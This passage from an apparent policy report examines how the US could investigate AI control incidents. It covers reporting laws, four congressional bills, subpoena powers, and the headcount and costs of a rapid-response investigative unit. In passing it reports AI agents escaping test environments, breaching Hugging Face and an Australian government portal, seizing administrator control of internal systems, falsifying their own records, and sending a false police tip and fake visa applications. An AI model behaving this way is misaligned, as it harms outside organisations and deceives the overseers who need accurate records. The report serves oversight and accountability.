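- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The breach injured nobody, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage near $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception category applies. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception. But the known examples were minor, so officials could reasonably doubt that they showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

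The outside investigators found those entries only on their last visit. A developer may therefore not know it has a reportable case of deception until someone investigates, and SB 53 does not require an investigation.

### Reporting to the White House

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force announced that developers must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the Force expects developers to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. The Force did not specify how it would check compliance or what penalties would apply, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report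 incidents*.

The process does not exist yet. Hoefer reports that at the Force's first formal meeting, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, was assigned to design it. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027. Clayton has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

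In November the Force moved from issuing warnings to proposing incentives, though two accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when an AI-driven attack overwhelms their defenses. After a breach like July's, the first version would help OpenAI and the second would help Hugging Face.

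Developers can also voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the NSA and to CAISSI, a NIST center. CAISSI is poorly placed to investigate them. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center to report informally to one of its offices. An investigator in that position would find it hard to publish findings that embarrassed the administration.

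### Four bills

Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to the same party, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The design is close to that of the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

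Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Their proposed board would be part of CISA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and open each investigation by majority vote.

The other two bills are mainly about regulation. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports and outside audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system.

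| | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major cyber incidents on federal civilian systems and others, particularly critical infrastructure; near misses | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI | Theft of or tampering with weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, or deception of the developer | A covered incident outside structured testing |
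| Host | Independent board, coordinating with the Commerce Secretary | CISA | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Subpoena power | Yes | None reported; the bill sets rules on access to information | None in the reporting section; auditors get access to records and staff | None reported; the department can order a shutdown |
| Own staff | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts | None reported beyond the board | Officials who review developers' reports | No investigators reported |
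| Deadline | None reported | None reported | Developer reports within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Developer reports within 15 days |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | Published criteria; recommendations | Yearly anonymized summary from 2028 | None reported |
| Effect on liability | No finding of fault | No civil or criminal liability from a review | Penalties of up to $1 million a day | Penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

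None of the four proposals appears to provide for on-call investigators. Markey's bill comes closest, because a board with its own engineers and forensic experts could set up a duty rotation without further legislation. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, even a well-staffed board would have to vote before starting an investigation, whereas a few NTSB officials can launch a go-team in one conference call. The board could avoid the delay by voting in advance to let its chair open urgent cases.

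In November, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they also describe as a rapid-response body. It would use members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess what caused an incident, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This could keep Congress informed, but a caucus has no right to a developer's logs.

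### Incidents during testing

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and OpenAI had not released the main model.

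There is a reasonable case for excluding some test results from reporting requirements, because developers run these tests to provoke dangerous behavior and would otherwise have to file a report every time they succeeded. But the exclusion should end when an agent reaches a system that belongs to someone else, since many of the serious incidents in 2026 began in tests.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles testing better than California's law. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, but it drops the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must cause death or injury. It excludes tests from the deception category only. A report must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

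The difference could have mattered after OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. The bill's definitions don't settle whether this counted as loss of control. If it did, the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests by then, and a Commerce official reading the report could have asked why. The official would have had to rely on persuasion, because the reporting section gives the department no power to stop a test or send anyone to investigate.

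The penalties may not hurry the largest companies much. A developer that filed 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. For a company in the bill's top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, that would be at most 0.6 percent of its revenue over that period. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

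Markey wrote his bill with escapes from test environments in mind, but whether it applies depends on which systems the agents reach. ExecutiveGov says the board would cover federal civilian systems and non-federal ones, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. A government agency's computers would count, and a company that hosts AI models might. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would be hard to include, because the model sent a message through a public website and did not break into anything. The ROOT CAUSE Act probably has the same problem, because both boards would investigate cyber incidents and many control incidents involve no hacking.

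### Designs from outside Congress

GovAI recommends closing these gaps in the reporting laws themselves. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation, followed by a plan to fix the failure, checks that the developer carried out the plan, and a way to share the lessons with other companies.

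It also recommends specifying in law which data developers must preserve, and making it easier to tell whose agent carried out an action. Hugging Face could not work that out from its own records. Better attribution would let a victim ask the right company for records before they expire.

In 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommended a broader system, with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from anyone else with relevant knowledge, and an accessible channel for the public. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. Under its proposal, an independent agency would investigate the root causes of the most significant cases, as transport boards do.

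Markey's bill would make near-miss reports voluntary and anonymous, while GovAI wants them to be mandatory. A mandatory rule would catch more cases from developers, but it needs a clear definition of a near miss, or companies will either report everything or argue that nothing qualified. A voluntary channel suits affected organizations, and a unit could have both kinds of reporting.

In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that the government must examine systemic failures to guide meaningful regulation. Congressional committees already have subpoena power, so they could begin in January without a new law. They are better suited to questioning executives about a decision than to replaying a model, and company lawyers will treat a televised hearing as a threat. A committee could still obtain records that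 a future board would need.

### Consent against compulsion

The strongest evidence for relying on consent is how much OpenAI gave its invited investigators. A subpoena is poorly suited to finding evidence the investigator does not know exists. Nobody outside OpenAI knew in July that the agents had improvised a message board, so a subpoena drafted then might not have covered it.

Consent worked there because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The Australian breach is a better test of what companies do when an incident is not yet public. Johnson reports that OpenAI's agents entered a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, in June, and that OpenAI learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell his government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox. That date supports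 the 84-day delay given in the TechRadar column.

A subpoena would not have helped in August either, because no investigator knew there was anything to ask about. A reporting deadline would have helped more. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period would have started when OpenAI had reason to believe a critical safety incident had occurred, although the report would have gone to the Commerce Department rather than to Australia.

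Subpoena power is useful once an investigator knows about an incident and the company refuses a particular request. At a 2024 Senate hearing on the Cyber Safety Review Board, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a policy institute, argued that subpoena power would help when a company has a profit motive for withholding information. Another witness disagreed, according to The Washington Times (2024).

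The two approaches work best together. An investigator can ask first and let the company's engineers explain which records exist. If the company tries to exclude its safeguards from the inquiry, as OpenAI did, the investigator can subpoena the missing part. Most companies would probably reach an agreement before that point, since refusing would only delay the request and draw attention to it.

A subpoena is also slow. If a company resists, the investigator may need a court order, and a log kept for only 90 days could be deleted before the court rules. The duty to preserve evidence therefore has to begin automatically when the incident occurs, as it does for an aircraft's operator. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section requires developers to keep audit reports and any passages they redact, but it does not mention agents' logs.

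### Objections from companies and their defenders

**Liability.** Both board bills address companies' fear of lawsuits by separating investigation from blame, but this may protect them less than it seems to. Infosecurity Magazine reports that reviews under the ROOT CAUSE Act "would not assign civil or criminal liability." A plaintiff could still quote such a review in court unless the law forbids it, as it does for the NTSB's analysis.

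GovAI suggests testing a safe harbor, which would protect a company that reports early and honestly. To be fair to victims, it should cover the report and staff interviews but leave the underlying logs available to a court. The Force's 12-month policy would be weaker because federal agencies' promise not to act would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked where current laws were inadequate. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, traced the Hugging Face breach to human decisions about test environments, credentials and supervision. He is probably right, which is a reason to investigate those decisions. The main federal hacking law requires intent to enter a computer without authorization,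 which prosecutors may be unable to show if nobody told the AI agent to break in. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices, but a case against one company would not necessarily warn its competitors about a flaw they share.

**Trade secrets.** Investigators would see training methods and unreleased models worth billions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act has workable rules for its auditors. They would get unredacted records, but the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict what they copied or took away. A developer could redact published documents if it explained why and sent the government the full text. An investigation board could adopt the same rules, except that the board, rather than the company, should decide what to remove from its report.

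A public account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape, and a stolen model might be in the hands of a foreign intelligence service. To protect national security, the board could put such details in a classified annex and employ some investigators with security clearances. The harder problem is that secrecy can just as easily hide an official's mistake. The board should therefore publish a summary of the cause in general terms, and cleared members of Congress should be able to read the rest.

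A developer could face duplicate inquiries from the Force, the Federal Trade Commission, several congressional committees, state attorneys general and a new board at once. The Justice Department created its own task force in October, partly to prevent conflicts among its cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That task force coordinates the department's prosecutors and civil lawyers, but an engineer might still have to explain the same alert to several agencies.

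A board could reduce the burden if it had first access to the evidence and shared a common factual record, as the NTSB does. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, a state's existing case over a reporting violation pauses if the US Attorney General sues over the same violation.

### What happens to the bills in January

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. If the bill fails, he should be able to press for a new version, because from January he will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. The ROOT CAUSE Act was introduced only in mid-November. Markey's board bill will also have to be reintroduced unless Congress adds it to a larger bill in the last weeks of the session.

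The FRONTIER Act is being revised before it lapses. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new requirements on incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws and would require more incident reporting. She had not released its text, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with 56 of 100 Senate seats. That improves the prospects for Markey's proposal, but most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto it. The Republican-led ROOT CAUSE Act could be the basis for a compromise, because both bills would create a board that finds causes without assigning fault. The sponsors would have to agree on whether the board belongs inside CISA and whether it can issue subpoenas. The Cyber Safety Review Board's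 dismissal is a good argument for making the new board independent of CISA.

Even if a law passed early in 2027, investigators would not be in place quickly. The president would have to nominate board members and the Senate would have to confirm them before the board could vote on anything. The board would also have to recruit staff, which has been slow at the CSB. Herr (2024) told senators that the United States created its first body for investigating civil aviation accidents in the 1920s but did not settle on the present form of the NTSB until the 1970s.

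## Staffing an AI rapid-response unit

A US rapid-response unit for AI incidents would need about 45 people and cost roughly $17 million to $30 million a year to keep one full team always ready to leave. Keeping two full teams ready would take about 79 people and cost $33 million to $61 million a year. These figures come from an illustrative design, not proposed legislation, and depend heavily on how many incidents occur.

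The United Kingdom has announced a similar body. Its 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents," according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. At $1.33 to the pound, that would pay for the one-team American design for about two to three years.

### Eight roles

The illustrative team has eight members. The specialist in the affected sector changes with the case, since an agent might disrupt a hospital one month and a bank the next. The unit would therefore borrow that person from another agency and employ the other seven itself.

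| Role | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investigator | Confirms the severity level; agrees on a contact at the developer | Runs the daily meeting; recommends any urgent warning | Publishes the confirmed facts; decides which questions need longer work |
| Agent behavior | Obtains transcripts and checks a random sample for gaps | Builds the timeline; runs the first replays | Tests rival explanations with more replays |
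| Training and evaluation | Confirms which model acted; has the developer stop deleting checkpoints | Examines the test, its scoring and any impossible tasks | Searches training records for similar behavior that earned a reward |
| Security forensics | Secures copies of memory, disks and credential logs | Compares the developer's logs with those of the organizations the agent reached | Looks for evidence that an outsider directed the agent |
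| Infrastructure | Lists the cloud services and tools the agent could use | Builds an isolated copy of the environment | Finds other companies that use the same faulty component |
| Human and organizational factors | Asks everyone who handled an alert to write a separate account | Interviews on-call staff and their managers | Explains why they let the agent continue or stopped it |
| Affected sector | Asks the affected organizations what happened and to keep their logs | Measures the harm | Checks whether similar organizations face the same danger |
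| Legal and evidence officer | Sends the preservation notice; starts the custody record | Negotiates access; prepares a subpoena if the developer refuses | Checks the public account for personal data and dangerous details |

Most of the first day's work consists of phone calls and preserving evidence, so it can start before anyone travels.

The agent behavior specialist has the least established job. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a check of the final booking would miss. The specialist would therefore have to develop testing methods between cases as well as use them during investigations.

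These specialists would also need access to the model. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes giving a government agency extensive "black-box" access (sending a model inputs and observing what it does) and some "white-box" access to its internal workings. He notes that current tools cannot reliably explain a model's output from its internals, so white-box access would mainly speed up the black-box tests.

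### Three severity levels

| Level | Team | Events that call for it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remote review | Two investigators for about five days | An agent exceeded its limits, or nearly did, but caused no serious harm and the developer can stop it | The duty officer |
| 2. Partial team | Four investigators, ready to leave within 12 hours | An agent entered an outside organization's systems or gained administrator-level control of the developer's own; misuse or a shared failure harmed many people; or a Level 1 event went unnoticed for 30 days | The duty officer and a lead investigator |
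| 3. Full team | All eight roles, ready to leave within four hours | The developer cannot confirm that it can stop the system; someone stole a dangerous model's weights; a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; someone died or suffered a serious injury; or many agents attacked outsiders for reasons nobody yet understands | The director, in a conference call |

When officials are unsure, they should choose the higher level and send people home later, as the NTSB does. None of the criteria requires them to know whether someone instructed the agent.

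Under these rules, the false tip to the Philadelphia police would be Level 2 because Anthropic took 72 days to notice it. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would also be Level 2. The visa applications would be Level 1 unless they had also gone unnoticed for a month. The attack on Hugging Face would require a full team.

OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory would have been at least Level 2. If OpenAI had reported it that day, four investigators could have been on site when the company resumed cyber tests two days later. They could have asked how OpenAI knew the agents had no other way onto the internet.

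Ortega suggests a different trigger. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovery. This would catch near misses and settle in advance what counts as an incident. But his proposal covers only publicly released systems, and many of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. The unit could also ask developers for written claims about their test environments. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in a test could not reach the internet, for example, that claim would have been false by late May.

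### Headcount for one team and for two

With four people sharing each on-call duty, the seven permanent roles need 28 investigators. One watch-desk seat, staffed day and night to take reports, needs another five people.

| | One full team | Two simultaneous full teams |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 28 | 56 |
| Watch desk | 5 | 5 |
| Engineers for the replay laboratory and data | 4 | 8 |
| Director, lawyers, security, writers, press and administration | 8 | 10 |
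| **Total** | **45** | **79** |

If investigators accepted being on call one week in three instead of one in four, two teams would need 42 investigators and the total would fall to 65. That would save money, but illness or a long case would disrupt the schedule more easily.

The number of incidents determines whether these people would have enough to do. The calculation below assumes that a Level 1 case takes 10 investigator-days, a Level 2 case 100 and a Level 3 case 400, including work after the team returns. Each investigator has 219 working days a year and spends a quarter of them on exercises, building tools and studying new models, which leaves 164 for cases.

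The middle scenario extends the TechRadar columnist's count of about 30 disclosures in four months to a full year. The busy scenario does the same with his estimate of 80 incidents, and the quiet scenario uses a third of the middle figure. The division among levels is a guess.

| | Quiet year | Middle | Busy year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 30 | 90 | 240 |
| Level 1, 2 and 3 cases | 24, 5 and 1 | 72, 15 and 3 | 192, 40 and 8 |
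| Investigator-days | 1,140 | 3,420 | 9,120 |
| Investigators needed for this work | 7 | 21 | 56 |
| Chance that a single full team is already away | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that two full teams are both away | 0.3% | 2% | 12% |

The last two rows use the telephone-exchange formula and assume that each Level 3 case occupies a team for 30 days. They understate the problem because Level 2 cases would use some of the same people.

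In a quiet year, there would be enough casework for only seven of the 28 investigators. In the middle scenario, they would be reasonably busy, and the unit would have to send a reduced team to about one Level 3 incident in five. In a busy year, a unit with one team would be overwhelmed, and even two teams would have no spare time.

Staffing needs also depend on the effort estimates. If each Level 3 case took 800 days instead of 400, the middle scenario would need all 28 investigators. A case involving hundreds of agents could easily take that long.

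### What the unit would cost

The lower estimate uses the NTSB's running cost of about $326,000 per full-time employee, of which about $241,000 is pay and benefits. The Chemical Safety Board's cost is similar, at about $343,000 for each of its 42 staff. The higher estimate doubles the NTSB's pay and benefits figure for investigators only, to compete better with AI companies.

Computing costs are harder to estimate. The outside investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing, mainly to analyze records. The lower estimate assumes the same amount for a Level 3 case and $100,000 for a Level 2 case. The higher estimate triples both amounts because replaying agents many times could use much more computing.

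| | One team, middle scenario | Two teams, busy year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overhead | $14.7 million to $21.4 million | $25.8 million to $39.3 million |
| Computing | $2.7 million to $8.1 million | $7.2 million to $21.6 million |
| **Total** | **$17 million to $30 million** | **$33 million to $61 million** |

These totals exclude the one-time cost of secure offices and a laboratory. A developer could supply the computing, as OpenAI did, but the unit should keep enough money to run its most important tests elsewhere. Otherwise the developer could limit an investigation by restricting the unit's computing credits.

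Even the most expensive version would cost less than half as much as running the NTSB, but the cheapest would still cost more than running the main US center for testing AI models.

### What governments have now

That US center, CAISSI (called CAISI until recently), receives $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The same article reports that the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two funding comparisons agree fairly well without the loan, and both are consistent with the British annual budget of about £66 million reported in Mint's *AI oversight*.

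The British institute will receive an additional £120 million for testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but this would not by itself provide investigators on call. The institute also depends on American cooperation. It only recently resumed examining frontier models after the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from doing so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British unit investigating an American model could face the same obstacle during an emergency.

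CAISI has useful experience despite its size. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It can test in classified settings and draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. The taskforce is the closest the government has to a roster for AI investigations, though it was set up to test models rather than to deploy at short notice.

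Its leadership is much less stable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, and his successor resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An agency this small would struggle to take on emergency investigations while losing three senior people.

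CISA is much larger but has lost around 1,000 employees since January 2025, roughly a third of its workforce. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that those lost include members of its red teams, which simulate attacks to find weaknesses. People with those skills would suit the unit's forensics and infrastructure roles. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that CISA now wants to hire hundreds of people, though its latest budget proposal calls for further cuts. The bill he describes would make the agency check whether it still has the staff and training it needs, including for incident response.

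*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has also reduced its help to the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts warned the White House's AI task force could struggle to work with those operators because it does not include CISA. An investigative unit would need the same contacts to find specialists in the affected sector, so it should have its own agreements with the agencies that oversee hospitals, banks, utilities and police forces, and not rely on CISA for every introduction.

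### Pay, clearances and borrowed specialists

The main federal pay scale capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025. With benefits worth a third of salary, someone at the cap would cost about $260,000, so the lower estimate for the unit already assumes mostly senior staff. Paying investigators twice as much would require a special legal exemption.

The Department of Homeland Security already has a separate pay system, with a higher limit, for cybersecurity specialists. A unit inside CISA, which is part of the department, might be able to use it. An independent board would need similar authority in its own law. Otherwise, the less independent CISA unit would be easier to staff.

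Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the people who test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to CAISI for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the center $20 million a year, said it would eventually need closer to $100 million. With that much money, the center could support an investigative unit without giving up most of its testing.

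ExecutiveGov reports that the BRIDGE AI Act, from Representative Vince Fong of California, would create a pilot program at CISA to bring in specialists from national laboratories, federally funded research centers, universities and companies. The program could help the unit fill its agent behavior and training roles, where experience at a developer is most valuable. These recruits could not work on cases involving their former employers, so the unit should avoid hiring more than one of the four people in any specialty from the same developer. Otherwise, one incident at that developer could rule out half the specialty's staff.

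Security clearances would slow recruitment further. A top-secret clearance can take many months, and a newcomer may be unable to see classified evidence in the meantime. Most of the records in the 2026 incidents were commercial rather than classified, so new staff could start on cases with similar records while they waited. At least one cleared person in each specialty should be on call at all times. Borrowing people from national laboratories would help, since many already have clearances.

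### A dedicated unit, a roster or contracts

| | Dedicated unit | Roster across agencies | Contracts with independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Investigators are on call | Supervisors must release people from other jobs | Fast if the contract guarantees availability |
| Technical skill | Strong if the unit can recruit | Depends on what agencies already have | Strongest in agent behavior and evaluation |
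| Main conflict of interest | Hopes of a later job at a developer | Members may have tested or approved the system | Firms may want work from the same developers |
| Legal power | Whatever its law provides | Whatever the host agency has | None of their own |
| Main weakness | Too little work in quiet years | Too little time in busy ones | Access and continuity depend on the contract |

A roster is the cheapest of these options in a quiet year. Thirty-two people, four for each of the eight roles, could train for 10 days a year while nine permanent staff ran the watch desk and organized exercises. At the NTSB's cost per employee and the lower estimate for computing, this would cost about $6 million, including the time members spent on cases.

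The roster would work much less well in the middle scenario, where 3,420 investigator-days would take each member an average of 107 days, about half the working year. Few supervisors would agree to that, particularly at agencies that have just lost staff. In a quiet year each member would spend about 36 days on cases, which is demanding but possible.

The government could contract for skills it lacks. The outside investigation at OpenAI showed what a few experienced evaluators can do in six days with the company's cooperation. But developers who choose their own evaluators can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, as the AP points out. If the government hired the evaluators, a developer could not drop them mid-case, but it could still refuse them access unless an official had the power to require it. An evaluator that tested a model before release should not investigate why its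 own tests missed a problem.

Combining the three would suit the present uncertainty better than any one alone. The unit could start with two permanent investigators in each of the seven specialties, two roster members to share each duty rotation with them, and a separate list of sector specialists. With the watch desk and eight support staff, it would employ 27 people and cost about $10 million to $15 million in a quiet year. Contractors could help with large replays or an unfamiliar kind of model, while the unit's own staff controlled and interpreted the evidence.

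The 14 permanent investigators would have about 2,300 days a year for casework, which is twice what the quiet scenario requires and two-thirds of what the middle scenario requires. The unit should therefore start hiring if cases take up more than about 2,000 days a year, without waiting for a backlog.

### Objections to the design

AI incidents can move faster than people can travel. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the UK government acknowledged that a major incident involving agents could unfold more quickly and widely than the emergencies governments are built for. A team that had to fly in would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

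The objection that investigators would arrive too slowly is strong if their job is to contain an incident, but weaker if their job is to investigate it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and on 29 July it agreed to let METR's team in. A flight from Washington to San Francisco takes about six hours, so travel doesn't explain most of the nine-day delay. Access terms agreed in advance, a watch desk and remote copies of records would save far more time than faster travel. The unit could also base some investigators near San Francisco, where several leading developers have their offices. These changes would make the unit fast enough to investigate, but developers and cyber-response teams would still have to contain the incident.

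A large dedicated unit could fail if it had too few serious cases. If incidents became rare, 28 investigators would have little to do, and exercises would replace only part of the practice they missed. A core of 14 would cope better with a quiet year, because casework of all kinds would fill about half its available time. If casework stayed below 1,000 days for two years in a row, Congress should reduce the permanent staff further or move them into an agency that tests models, while keeping the roster and the watch desk.

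A drop in reported cases alone would not justify that decision, because developers might be detecting or disclosing fewer incidents. The unit should compare its caseload with reports from affected organizations and findings from outside auditors. It would also need a reporting duty that covers incidents during testing, or it could be idle while serious cases went unreported.

Skills also go out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI laboratory three years ago may know little about how its current agents share work or how it trains them. Short appointments would bring in newer knowledge but create vacancies. If all 28 investigators in the dedicated unit served three-year terms, about nine would leave each year. If each post stayed empty for nine months while the unit recruited and cleared a replacement, seven posts, a quarter of the total, would typically be vacant.

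Only some of the roles need such frequent turnover. Interviewing, evidence handling and running a team change slowly, so lead investigators, legal officers and human factors specialists could stay for a whole career. Three-year terms make more sense for the 12 people in agent behavior, training and evaluation, and infrastructure, about four of whom would leave each year. The unit would know their departure dates, so it could start recruiting nine months early and avoid most gaps. The career staff would keep up through placements at developers and by working on CAISSI's evaluations between cases, but they could not later investigate a model they had tested.

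Developers can outbid the government for almost anyone, and even doubled government pay would not match what the best researchers could earn. But the unit needs only eight people with recent experience in agent behavior or training, and two of each would be enough for the smaller core. Doubling pay and benefits for all eight would add about $1.9 million a year, which the government could afford if Congress permitted it. Some people would also take lower pay for a few years to do work they considered important.

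CAISSI's experience suggests that pay is not the only problem. It employs Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning models, so the government can attract at least some leading researchers. Burns had also accepted a government job but lost it in four days, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Transformer reports, and a higher salary would not have kept him. Before recruiting anyone, the unit would need a founding law that protects career investigators from dismissal over a former employer or an unwelcome finding.
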